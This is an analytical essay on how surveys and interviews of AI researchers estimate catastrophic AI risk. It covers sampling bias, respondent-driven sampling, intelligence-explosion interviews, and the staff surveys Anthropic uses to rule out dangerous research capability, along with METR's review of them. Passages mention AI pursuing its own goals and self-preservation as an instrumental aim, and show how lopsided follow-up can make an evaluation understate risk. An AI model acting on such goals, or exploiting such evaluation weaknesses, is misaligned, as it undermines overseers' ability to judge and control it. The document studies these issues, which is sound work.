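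The format of a question can affect estimates even more than the choice of experts. In research that AI Impacts cites, Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the probability of extinction as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The answers were nearly a million times lower, a reduction that would turn 5% into roughly 1 in 20 million.

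Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that people who meant a tiny number would more naturally have answered 0% or 1% than 5%. This is a reasonable defence of the survey, especially since many respondents gave answers well above 5%. Still, an organiser who changes both the panel and the question format cannot attribute the new result to either change.

### The same opinions in a different mix

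Field gave everyone the same nine statements, so differences between professions cannot be due to different questions. The table shows average agreement with five of the statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
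| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Suppose an organiser recruits a panel in which half the members are safety researchers, a quarter are academics and a quarter work in industry. If they all answer as their group did in Field's survey, the panel's average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated is

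0.50 × 1.57 + 0.25 × 3.27 + 0.25 × 3.57 = 2.5.

The average in Field's survey was 3.13, slightly above the neutral score of 3. With the new mix of respondents, the average shifts from slight agreement to mild disagreement, even though no individual's answer changes.

However, these averages come from very few people. Field does not state the size of each group, but all nine averages for safety researchers fit a group of seven (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7), and all nine for industry fit a group of 14 (3.57 is 50 ÷ 14). If one of seven safety researchers had answered 5 instead of 1, that group's average would have been 2.14 and the imaginary panel's about 2.8. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, so they may have been more alike than safety researchers in general.

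Even with such small groups, the 1.7-point gap between safety researchers and academics is hard to attribute to chance, but chance could easily explain the 0.3-point gap between academics and people in industry. The direction of the smaller gap also depends on the statement. People in industry were slightly more likely than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, but less likely to think that AGI was too distant to matter or that safety work was a waste of time.

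Based on these figures, a panel organiser should pay more attention to the number of safety specialists than to the split between universities and companies. Replacing half of an all-academic panel with people from industry would raise its average on the first statement by 0.15, while replacing that half with safety researchers would lower it by 0.85.

The larger surveys also found only modest differences between university and company researchers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median academic and the median industry researcher both put the probability of an outcome like extinction at 5% or more. In the London survey, company researchers were more likely than researchers elsewhere to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but about as likely to say that most people do not understand those risks.

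Company researchers in the London survey also had somewhat different worries from university researchers. They more often named hype (7% compared with 4%) and the effect on jobs (9% compared with 7%), but almost none named environmental damage, compared with 2% of university researchers. An employer's interests might explain the difference on environmental damage, but they explain the difference on hype less convincingly, since hype helps AI companies attract investment.

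Industry scientists were always the least worried group in the chemical surveys, but the AI surveys do not show the same consistent pattern. One reason may be that many people in the AI industry have no personal stake in whether catastrophic risks are real. An engineer who uses AI to sort insurance claims would probably keep the same job whatever the public came to believe about superintelligence.

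### Why safety specialists give higher estimates

The AI safety leaders polled in February 2026 gave a median probability of 25%, five times the 5% that conference authors gave in 2023. The questions were similar, except that the safety leaders considered only the period before 2100, which should, if anything, have lowered their estimates. AI progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the surveys, which may have raised the safety leaders' estimates.

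The safety leaders also disagreed widely among themselves. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with a mean of 34%, and nine of the 59 gave 70% or more.

Selection explains some of the difference between the two surveys, since few people who dismiss the risk would attend such a summit. But safety specialists have also spent more time studying the arguments.

Field puts more weight on familiarity with the arguments. Only 21% of respondents knew a fair amount about "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as self-preservation. People who knew the term better were less likely to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving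 AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

Worried people are more likely to read about AI safety, so these associations do not show that reading about it makes people worried. The link is also fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

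Field also ran a small experiment in which respondents rated the nine statements, read one of four short passages chosen at random, and rated the statements again. Three passages warned about powerful technology, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more worried, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

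The warnings had less effect than we would expect if scepticism came mainly from never having heard the arguments. But a five-minute excerpt is a poor substitute for months of study, and only 87 people got past this part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could have missed a modest effect.

In Field's survey, safety researchers were slightly less familiar than other respondents with some technical concepts in machine learning. An organiser who recruits only safety specialists would therefore miss some expertise about how current systems work, as well as the opinions of people who find warnings about AI risk unconvincing.

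### The dispute over who replied

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that Grace's 2023 survey might have been biased towards alarm. One possible cause is non-response. About 85% of the people invited did not take part, and researchers already worried about AI may have been more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues point out that an organisation focused on existential risk ran the survey, and they object to asking researchers for probabilities as though they had privileged knowledge of the future. This criticism would apply even if everyone had replied. It is a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger, but it does not show that the survey misreports what researchers believe.

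Grace argues that non-response had little effect on the median. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team offered payment and sent repeated reminders, which should have brought in people with no special interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction.

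The team also asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Only 10.3% said it was a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them had given answers above the median, removing them would shift the median to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which Grace reports was still 5%. People who had thought about the subject only a little, or very little, also gave a median of 5%.

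This is strong evidence that safety enthusiasts did not create the result, but weaker evidence about the people who never replied, who may differ from respondents in other ways. For example, some might dislike speculative questions and also find the idea of extinction absurd.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference would have to be. If the 45th percentile was 5%, then at least 55% of respondents gave an answer of 5% or more. Taking the share as exactly 55%, the median for the whole field would drop below 5% if fewer than about 49% of non-respondents would have given such an answer, because

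15% × 55% + 85% × 49% ≈ 50%.

Respondents and non-respondents could quite plausibly differ by six percentage points, so the field's true median could be somewhat lower than 5%. The difference would probably have to be much larger for the median to be negligible.

Direct evidence about non-respondents is scarce. In 2024 Grace's team gave people who declined the survey a link to explain why, but only 12 out of tens of thousands used it. Two said they wanted to avoid the effects they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down or attention being diverted from present-day harms. Twelve volunteers are too few to estimate how common these motives are.

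Demographic differences in response rates affected the results in different ways. Women were about two thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part, and they generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, so better representation of this group would have raised the risk estimates.

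The answers from people who had barely thought about the subject help to show that the sample was not full of enthusiasts. But someone who cannot remember thinking about superhuman machines has little basis for choosing 5%, and may simply have picked a small round number. Grace points out that respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher answers, so the median does not depend on such guesses.

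AI Impacts contrasts its own response rate of 15% with 4% for the London survey. The 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question in Grace's AI Impacts survey, whereas the 4% includes only the 4,260 people whose answers the London team analysed. O'Donovan and colleagues report a London response rate of 7.6%, because 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited started the survey. About 5.3% of those invited finished it, compared with 14% in Grace's survey. On a like-for-like basis, Grace's response rate was therefore two to three times as high as London's, rather than nearly four times.

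The London team sent two reminders but offered no payment, which may explain much of the difference. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in their questions were probably more likely to reply. That could have shifted the results either way, since people keen to discuss AI's social effects might be worried about extinction or tired of hearing about it.

Self-selection is probably a bigger problem for the Delphi panel. Of the 826 people invited from the researchers' database or through other participants' nominations, 163 took part. The other 109 of the 272 experts (40%) presumably came through professional networks or the public self-nomination form. The researchers warn that experts who nominate themselves may be more worried than others in their field.

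### Who counts as "industry"

None of these surveys reveals much about insiders at frontier AI companies. Field's industry category was open to any engineer or researcher working on AI or a related field, so it would have included both a bank employee who builds fraud detection software and someone training OpenAI's next model. The London team grouped respondents by whether they worked in universities, companies or the public sector, so its company group also combines employees of companies that build frontier models with employees of those that only use AI.

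The Delphi panel shows how broad the category can be. Many of its members are named as co-authors, and the employers they list include IBM, Cisco, the telecoms company MTN and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which also funded the study. Few if any list a frontier AI company, although dozens describe themselves as independent. A bank that uses AI has some interest in how people see AI's risks, but far less than a company whose main product is a frontier model.

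Combining these employers can hide a large difference. Suppose that 10% of a survey's industry respondents work at frontier companies and put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, while the other 90% put it at 4%. The average for industry is

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 4% = 5.6%.

If academics average 5%, the organiser would conclude that working in industry makes almost no difference, even though the frontier staff's estimate is four times the academics'. An unusually low estimate from frontier staff would be just as hard to detect, because if they put the risk at 1%, the industry average would still be 3.7%.

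Even a survey that recorded each person's employer could miss many insiders. Grace and the London team found their participants through published papers, so they would have missed company staff who do not publish. O'Donovan and colleagues expect this problem to grow as more AI research moves into companies, which have reasons to keep their work secret. To find out what staff at frontier companies think, researchers have to seek them out and record where they work, though in a small sample an employer's name may be enough to identify someone.

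## Interviews inside AI companies and the effect of snowball sampling

Severin Field, who also ran the small survey comparing safety researchers, academics and people in industry, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI could automate AI research. Some people expect this to cause an intelligence explosion, in which each AI designs a better one until progress no longer needs people. Seven of the interviewees worked at frontier AI companies and four had previously worked at one. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes the recruitment method, so readers can judge how much it may have shaped the answers.

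### What the interviewees said

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and Field promised anonymity. Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen thought it would make other AI risks worse, and 17 feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

At least nine of the 14 interviewees who had never worked at a frontier company shared this concern, because 20 interviewees held it and only 11 were current or former frontier employees.

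However, the interview itself may have raised the number. Field discussed automated research at length before asking how it compared with other AI risks, and talking about a single danger for an hour probably makes it seem more important.

The counts also depend on how someone sorts each hour of conversation into categories. Field developed the themes alone, so there is no second reader's classification to compare, and the AI model Claude sorted the answers for the paper's charts. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 people interviewed expected companies to keep more of their advanced research systems for internal use, but in the chart of the 20 clear answers, only about ten people expected this and another six gave mixed answers. The summary and chart word this slightly differently, but the gap is a reason to treat the figure of 20 out of 25 as approximate too.

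### The divide between companies and universities

Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that all the interviewees at frontier companies said they and their colleagues regularly discussed AI improving itself. Academics had often given it little thought. Of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Company researchers mostly took this view, while academics more often thought AI would first need a conceptual breakthrough, for example in judging which original ideas are worth pursuing.

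Some people did not fit the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one company researcher expected gradual change instead of a sudden explosion.

Some interviewees attributed the divide to "deep believers" leaving universities to join the companies, which would be a selection effect. Others said that company staff had repeatedly watched AI exceed expectations, which would be an information effect. Sceptics pointed out that the companies answer to investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. Interviewees' theories about themselves and their rivals are useful suggestions, but they don't show which cause matters most.

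Academics may also hold back. A PhD student said that anyone who raised the possibility of an intelligence explosion at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought academics feared losing funding. If they are right, some academics are more worried than they admit in public, and this underreporting accounts for part of the gap. Anonymous interviews should have reduced the underreporting.

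Interviewees generally said their colleagues shared their views. The seven current employees may therefore represent fewer than seven independent opinions, especially if several came from the same company.

Using Claude to sort the answers could have slightly exaggerated the divide. The example prompt in the paper included the type of organisation each interviewee worked for. If an answer was ambiguous, that information might have biased Claude towards the category it associated with company researchers or academics. Hiding the employer until after the sorting would have prevented this.

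The gap may also have narrowed since 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft alongside many academics. This shows that the subject has become respectable among some prominent professors, but co-authors choose one another, so the list is weak evidence of what the average academic thinks.

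### Whom the search could find

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 (14%) took part. Seven came from a literature search, eight from conference workshops, and ten from professional contacts and referrals.

The researchers searched the literature for phrases such as "intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement", and deliberately contacted both critics and believers. This search would miss people who thought the idea too far-fetched to write about. The workshops covered subjects such as self-improving models and AI agents for science, and people who build such systems presumably expect them to work.

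A few invented numbers show how these filters can combine. Suppose 10% of AI researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously, and they are five times as likely as the rest to have written about it. They will make up

(10% × 5) ÷ (10% × 5 + 90%) = 36%

of the authors whom a search finds. If they are also twice as likely to accept an invitation, they will make up 53% of the interviewees. A small minority of the field has become a majority of the sample before anybody has recommended a friend.

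The personal contacts came partly through the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which connects new researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. Field and colleagues carried out the study as a MATS project, with MATS funding. People who know MATS fellows are more likely than most AI researchers to have thought about AI's dangers, and probably more likely to worry about them.

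Choosing people who are interested in a subject makes sense when the aim is to collect arguments, because people who have never considered a question have little to say about it. Field and colleagues say that collecting arguments was their aim. They acknowledge that their sample was not random, say they deliberately tried to include contrarians, and make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers. Their study is therefore good evidence of the reasons informed people give for their views, but it can't reliably show how common those views are.

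### Two earlier sets of interviews

Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024), three of whom worked or had recently worked at large AI companies. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the study. Jared Leibowich and colleagues interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

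| Study | People interviewed | Current or former staff of leading AI companies | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 8 | 3 | Publications, existing contacts, referrals |
| Forethought | 5 | 5 | Existing contacts |
| Field and colleagues | 25 | 11 | Publications, workshops, contacts and referrals |

All three studies relied partly on people the researchers already knew, and the one that sampled only company staff relied entirely on such people. Leibowich and colleagues call their sample small and biased, and think it best represents researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

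The Forethought interviewees disagreed even though they came from a shared network. They imagined replacing each employee of their company with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. One thought ten years of AI progress would then take four or five years, about twice the normal speed. Another thought 60 years of progress would take three, or 20 times the normal speed. The main reason for caution was that experiments would still need scarce computing power.

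Owen's interviewees also disagreed widely about the next five years. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from researchers' plain descriptions, which could automate half or more of their current work. At the other extreme, one called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper limit. Samples this small can show that company researchers and their peers disagree, but not how many hold each opinion.

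### Why researchers ask for referrals

No public list shows who has trained or tested unreleased AI models, so researchers cannot draw a random sample of those people. Snowball sampling needs no list. A colleague's recommendation also helps persuade people who would ignore a stranger's email, particularly if they have signed confidentiality agreements and are wary of outsiders.

The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn studied an extreme form of this problem in *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (1997). He calls a population hidden if it has no sampling frame and its members could be in danger if others knew they belonged to it, as with people who inject drugs. Many AI researchers list their jobs on LinkedIn, so they are not hidden in that sense, but speaking frankly about their employer could still harm them.

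The trouble with referrals is homophily. Imagine two groups of researchers, A and B, with different opinions about AI. When asked for a name, members of A suggest another member of A 90% of the time, and members of B suggest another member of B 70% of the time. If p is A's share of one round of recruits, its share of the next round is

0.9p + 0.3(1 − p).

If the initial interviewees are all in A, 90% of the first round of recruits are in A. In the second round, the share is 0.9 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 84%. The table shows this chain and one that starts entirely in B.

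| Round of referrals | A's share, starting in A | A's share, starting in B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting participants | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 2 | 84% | 48% |
| 3 | 80% | 59% |
| 4 | 78% | 65% |
| Eventually | 75% | 75% |

Two studies of the same field could therefore produce opposite majorities after two rounds only because they began with different people. The complete sample is even more lopsided because it includes the earlier rounds. If one member of A recruits two people and each of them recruits two more, about 88% of the seven people will be from A on average.

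With enough rounds, the starting point stops mattering and both chains settle at 75% A. This figure depends only on the two groups' referral habits, so it would be the same whether A made up 75% of the field, half of it or much less. A researcher who saw the percentages stop changing might wrongly conclude that the sample had become representative.

### Respondent-driven sampling

Heckathorn designed respondent-driven sampling to reduce these biases. *Methods for Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data* (Gile, Beaudry and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose between two and ten starting participants who differ from one another as much as possible. After being interviewed, each participant receives about three numbered coupons to pass to other members of the population, who can then take part and receive coupons of their own. Researchers pay participants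 for the interview and for each person they recruit.

Limiting how many coupons each participant can hand out stops a few sociable people from filling the sample and makes the recruitment chains extend further from the starting participants. Participants also don't have to give the researchers anyone's name, because their contacts decide for themselves whether to come forward. This could suit employees who would hesitate to identify a worried colleague.

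Heckathorn's original method relied on very strong assumptions to treat the sample's percentages as the population's. In 2004 and 2008 he and other researchers introduced a correction that weights people by how many contacts they have. Someone with many contacts has more chances to receive a coupon, so each answer counts in inverse proportion to the number of contacts:

estimate = Σ(yᵢ ÷ dᵢ) ÷ Σ(1 ÷ dᵢ).

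dᵢ is the number of people in the population whom participant i knows, and yᵢ is 1 if the participant has the characteristic of interest and 0 otherwise.

In the example above, suppose A and B have 100 members each, but members of A have 30 contacts in the field and members of B have ten. Once the chain has settled, a sample of 40 people will contain about 30 from A and ten from B. After weighting, A counts for 30 ÷ 30 = 1 and B for 10 ÷ 10 = 1, so the estimate is 50%, which is correct. If everyone has ten contacts instead, weighting leaves the estimate at 75%. This is also correct, because when everyone has the same number of contacts, A's and B's referral habits are possible only if A is three times as large as B.

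These calculations work only under demanding conditions. Goel and Salganik (2010), in *Assessing respondent-driven sampling*, list the assumptions behind the method:

- Researchers choose the starting participants independently, with a probability proportional to each person's number of contacts.
- Contacts are mutual, so that if one person could recruit another, the reverse is also true.
- Participants choose at random among their contacts.
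- Everyone who receives an invitation accepts.
- The same person can enter the sample more than once.
- The number of people someone recruits does not depend on that person's characteristics.
- Participants report their number of contacts accurately.

AI researchers would violate several of these assumptions. A junior engineer might recommend a famous scientist who has never heard of the engineer. Busy people decline invitations, as did most of the people Field and colleagues approached. Contacts are also hard to count. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) examined data from 53 samples and found that the reported number was imprecise for people with more than 15 contacts. Many AI researchers must know far more than 15 others, and one who reports 50 contacts instead of 100 will receive twice the proper weight.

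### Large errors even when the assumptions hold

Goel and Salganik tested the method on 85 real social networks for which they knew the correct answers. One consisted of 4,430 people at high risk of infectious disease in Colorado Springs, and the others were American schools. They ran 10,000 simulations in each network, each recruiting 500 people, with all of the method's assumptions satisfied.

The estimates were almost exactly right on average, but individual estimates were often far off. Goel and Salganik measured this variation with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. The typical design effect was 5.9 in the schools and 11 in Colorado Springs. A sample of 500 was therefore about as informative as a random sample of 85 people in the schools, or 45 in Colorado Springs. With the same design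 effects, 25 interviews would be about as informative as two to four random ones.

The method's usual margins of error were too narrow to reveal the problem. Intervals that should have contained the correct figure 95% of the time did so only 52% of the time for a typical characteristic in Colorado Springs, and 62% in the schools. *Network Structure and Biased Variance Estimation in Respondent Driven Sampling* (2013) also concludes that the standard formulas greatly understate the uncertainty.

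Weighting usually made little difference because most characteristics were only weakly related to how many contacts people had. It helped much more with the few that were more closely related, such as being a drug dealer. It should help with AI researchers if those who worry about AI know more people in the field than those who don't, but nobody seems to have measured this.

The errors are large because each recruit tends to resemble the recruiter, so a chain that enters one group may stay there for a long time. *Network driven sampling* (Rohe, 2015) shows that adding people reduces the error unusually slowly once the average number of recruits per person exceeds 1 ÷ λ², where λ measures how strongly the network divides into clusters. With two groups, A and B, λ is the share of A's referrals that stay in A plus the share of B's that stay in B, minus 1. Here λ is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6, so the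 threshold is about 2.8 recruits per person.

If each participant recruited three people, that would barely exceed this threshold and do little harm. But if the two groups named their own members 95% and 85% of the time, λ would be 0.8 and the threshold about 1.6. Halving the error with three recruits each would then require about 30 times as many people, compared with four times as many in a random sample. If company researchers and academics seldom recommend one another, a larger snowball sample may do little to show how the whole field divides.

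### Does it help to ask for people who disagree?

Field and colleagues tried to counter homophily by asking participants to recommend people who "might have thought deeply about this, might have a different angle, or disagree". This probably brought in opinions that an ordinary request for names would have missed. Sixteen of the 25 interviews contained some scepticism about explosive growth, and two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself. But we don't know how each sceptic was recruited, so we can't tell how much the request contributed.

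Asking interviewees to recommend people who disagree with them makes percentages harder to interpret. If every interviewee recommends one person who agrees and one who disagrees, the next round will be evenly divided, whether sceptics make up 50% of the field or 5%. The sample would cover the range of opinion better but would not show where most people stand. Weighting responses by each participant's number of contacts could not correct this, because that method assumes that participants choose among their contacts at random.

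The request also leaves out people who have no opinion. One PhD student told Field that most AI researchers did not think about the problem. No one would recommend them for having thought deeply about it, and a believer asked for an opponent will probably name a well-informed critic instead. Two people can disagree sharply about whether AI will automate research in three years or ten and still both consider it one of the greatest risks, so a request for disagreement could bring in both of them and no one who thinks the danger is small.

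For interviews meant to collect arguments, asking interviewees to recommend critics is still a sensible and easy precaution. Researchers could learn more from it by recording who recommended whom and reporting the results separately for each recruitment route. If 90% of the people recruited through contacts and 60% of those found through the literature search considered automated research a severe risk, readers would know that the overall figure depended heavily on the mix of the two groups.

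### The milestones a year later

Field also asked what developments would signal that AI was close to automating its own research. The table compares some of the answers with the situation in late 2026.

| Milestone | Who suggested it | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top results in mathematics and programming contests | Company researcher | Already reached when the interviews took place |
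| 10,000 lines of entirely correct code | Professor | Very probably reached, since AI wrote most of the code at leading companies |
| AI trains a model with very little human help | Non-profit researcher | Reached in demonstrations |
| Companies keep many of their most advanced systems internal | Non-profit forecaster | Partly reached |
| AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours | Company researcher | Not due until 2027 on the researcher's own reckoning |
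| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Non-profit researcher | Not established |

Field gives two examples of AI doing research on its own. The company Sakana built an "AI Scientist" that has produced peer-reviewed workshop papers, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a system that repeatedly changes its code, trains a model and decides whether to keep the change. Field also lists success at the International Mathematical Olympiad among the milestones AI has passed since the interviews, but the company researcher who mentioned the contests was describing recent results rather than forecasting them.

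The 40-hour milestone comes from a benchmark by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The benchmark measures how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a person. The company researcher thought 40 hours might be five doublings away and assumed one doubling every four months, which would put the milestone 20 months away, around spring 2027. At the slower average rate since 2019, one doubling every six months, AI would reach it in early 2028. Field points out that the trend has become harder to measure because tasks that take people several days are difficult to assemble.

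Anthropic reports that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, but says this probably does not make them eight times as productive.

Events since the interviews favour the view that progress would be rapid, which company researchers were more likely than academics to hold. But the milestones are a poor test of insiders' judgement, because most of those in the table came from people outside the companies and most had no date attached. The interviewees were describing what they would treat as evidence, not predicting that it would arrive within a year.

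Passing a milestone is also better evidence of what AI can do than of how dangerous it is. Someone could correctly predict that AI would train models by itself and still be wrong about whether people would lose control of it. A fairer test would be to ask company staff and academics for the probability of the same events by the same dates, then score both groups when the dates arrive. Owen's interviewees came closer to this by describing what they expected within five years, so their predictions can be checked in 2029, but eight people are too few to usefully compare employers.

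## When an AI company surveys its own staff to judge a model

An AI company can survey its own staff more easily than outside researchers, who have to persuade them to talk. Since 2025 Anthropic has surveyed small groups of its employees to help decide whether a new model is dangerously good at AI research. Anthropic picks the respondents, writes the questions and interprets the answers, and it may have to take extra precautions if the answers are alarming. The German banks that estimated their own borrowers' risk of default were in a similar position.

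### Why Anthropic began asking its staff

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, sets capability thresholds at which the company must take extra precautions. In 2025, one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model with this ability might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods of assessing risk could not keep up. If a model reached this threshold, Anthropic would have to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

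At first Anthropic relied mainly on automated tests of tasks such as making code run faster or training a small AI model. These tests can show that a model cannot do a researcher's job, but a model that passes may still be unable to manage a project lasting several weeks.

Models soon began to pass the tests. On one set of research tasks, Anthropic was confident that a model scoring below 0.6 was under the threshold. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.355 in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 that November. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made the test code run 427 times faster. Anthropic thought that even a 300-fold improvement would take an expert about 40 hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 acknowledged that most of the automated tests no longer helped to rule out the danger, and that the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

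### The four surveys

A system card is a company's published account of a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 describes the first survey, and its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 describes the second. In both surveys, employees spent more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks before giving their opinions. Anthropic reported the fourth survey in April 2026. It covered Claude Mythos Preview, a more powerful model that the company released only to selected partners.

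| Model | Who answered | Question | Threshold for ruling out the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 4 researchers | Could it completely automate a junior machine learning researcher? | Under half say yes, and the median productivity boost is below 3× | 0 of 4 said yes |
| Opus 4.5 | 18 technical staff, mainly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool | Same | Same | 0 of 18 said yes |
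| Opus 4.6 | 16 technical staff, including people in general research and infrastructure | Is there a more than 50% chance that three months of improvements could make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? | None set in advance | 5 of 16 said yes at first, none after follow-up |
| Mythos Preview | 18 people | Is it already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, or could it be after three months of improvements? | None given for the survey | 1 of 18 said it already was, and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |

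The "improvements" in the last two questions are to scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Anthropic did not explain how it chose the respondents for the first and fourth surveys. It also did not report how many people it invited to any of the surveys, so outsiders cannot estimate non-response bias.

The surveys do not show a reliable trend, because Anthropic changed both the question and the kind of people it asked. Respondents reported an average productivity gain of 220% from Opus 4.5 but 152% from Opus 4.6, which was the better model on almost every measure. The Opus 4.5 figure was probably higher because most of the earlier group were enthusiasts.

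Whether Opus 4.5 exceeded the limit also depended on the choice of average. The median gain was 100%, which made the typical respondent twice as productive, well under the limit of three times. The mean gain was 220%, or 3.2 times as productive, so Opus 4.5 would have exceeded the limit if Anthropic had based its threshold on the mean.

### How five became none

In their first answers about Opus 4.6, 11 of the 16 employees thought it was unlikely to become a drop-in replacement within three months. Three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

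Anthropic then contacted those five. Some of their other answers seemed inconsistent. For example, a respondent might think the model could replace a researcher but would struggle with a week-long task even with human help. According to the system card, all five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic disclosed the original answers, but elsewhere in the card it reported only that none of the 16 thought the model could do the job.

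Checking surprising answers is sensible, but checking only the alarming ones biases the result. Suppose 30 of 100 employees believe a model has crossed the threshold, and one in five people on each side misreads the question and gives the wrong answer. Then 24 of the 30 believers and 14 of the 70 sceptics say yes, 38 in total. If the company talks only to those 38, it will correct the 14 mistaken sceptics but miss the six believers who said no by mistake. Its count will fall from 38, which is eight too high, to 24, which is six too low. Interviewing a few of the people who said no would show whether they had misread the question too.

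Anthropic did not follow up on the answers about Mythos Preview. It suspected that follow-up would have lowered the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6. That may be right, but the company discounted the more worrying answers without talking to the people who gave them.

### METR's review

In a risk report published in February 2026, Anthropic used the Opus 4.6 survey as its main evidence that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. The testing non-profit METR reviewed part of the report and agreed with this conclusion, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate (METR, 2026). Without other evidence, it would probably have disagreed. It was reassured by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research.

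METR saw the full questionnaire, which the system card does not include, and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five employees Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the key question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR thought it would be more accurate to report that 15 people had answered no after the follow-up and one had not directly answered.

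This correction hardly changes the numbers, but it shows how much the result depended on Anthropic's interpretation. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, so METR published an updated review that no longer listed the missing answer as a problem.

METR had several objections to the questionnaire itself. Its title identified the survey's subject as "ASL 4", the stricter level of safeguards that might apply. The opening lines described the survey as one of the main inputs to the decision on whether to apply those safeguards. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems minor, but all could have encouraged employees to describe the model as less capable.

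METR considered it a more serious problem that the lowest probability respondents could choose for the model becoming a drop-in replacement was "<50%". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, which would be a strong reason for precautions, Anthropic would still have reported "none of 16", just as if they had all put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

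METR's independence was also limited, because its agreement with Anthropic allowed the company to veto publication of the review. Anthropic did not veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information. Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review of it but had not.

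### What 16 answers can show

Even a perfectly worded survey of 16 people leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose Anthropic had chosen the 16 at random from a large technical staff, and that a share p of the staff would say yes. The probability that nobody in the sample says yes is (1 − p)¹⁶. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) = 17%.

If none of the 16 employees surveyed thought the model could do the job, the result is therefore still compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with as many as about one in six of all employees thinking it could. The next table gives this upper limit, calculated for each survey by treating its sample as random.

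| Survey | Said yes | Upper limit for all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 0 of 4 | 53% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0 of 18 | 15% |
| Opus 4.6, after follow-up | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Opus 4.6, first answers | 5 of 16 | 55% |
| Mythos Preview, already a replacement | 1 of 18 | 24% |
| Mythos Preview, already or a 50% chance within three months | 5 of 18 | 50% |

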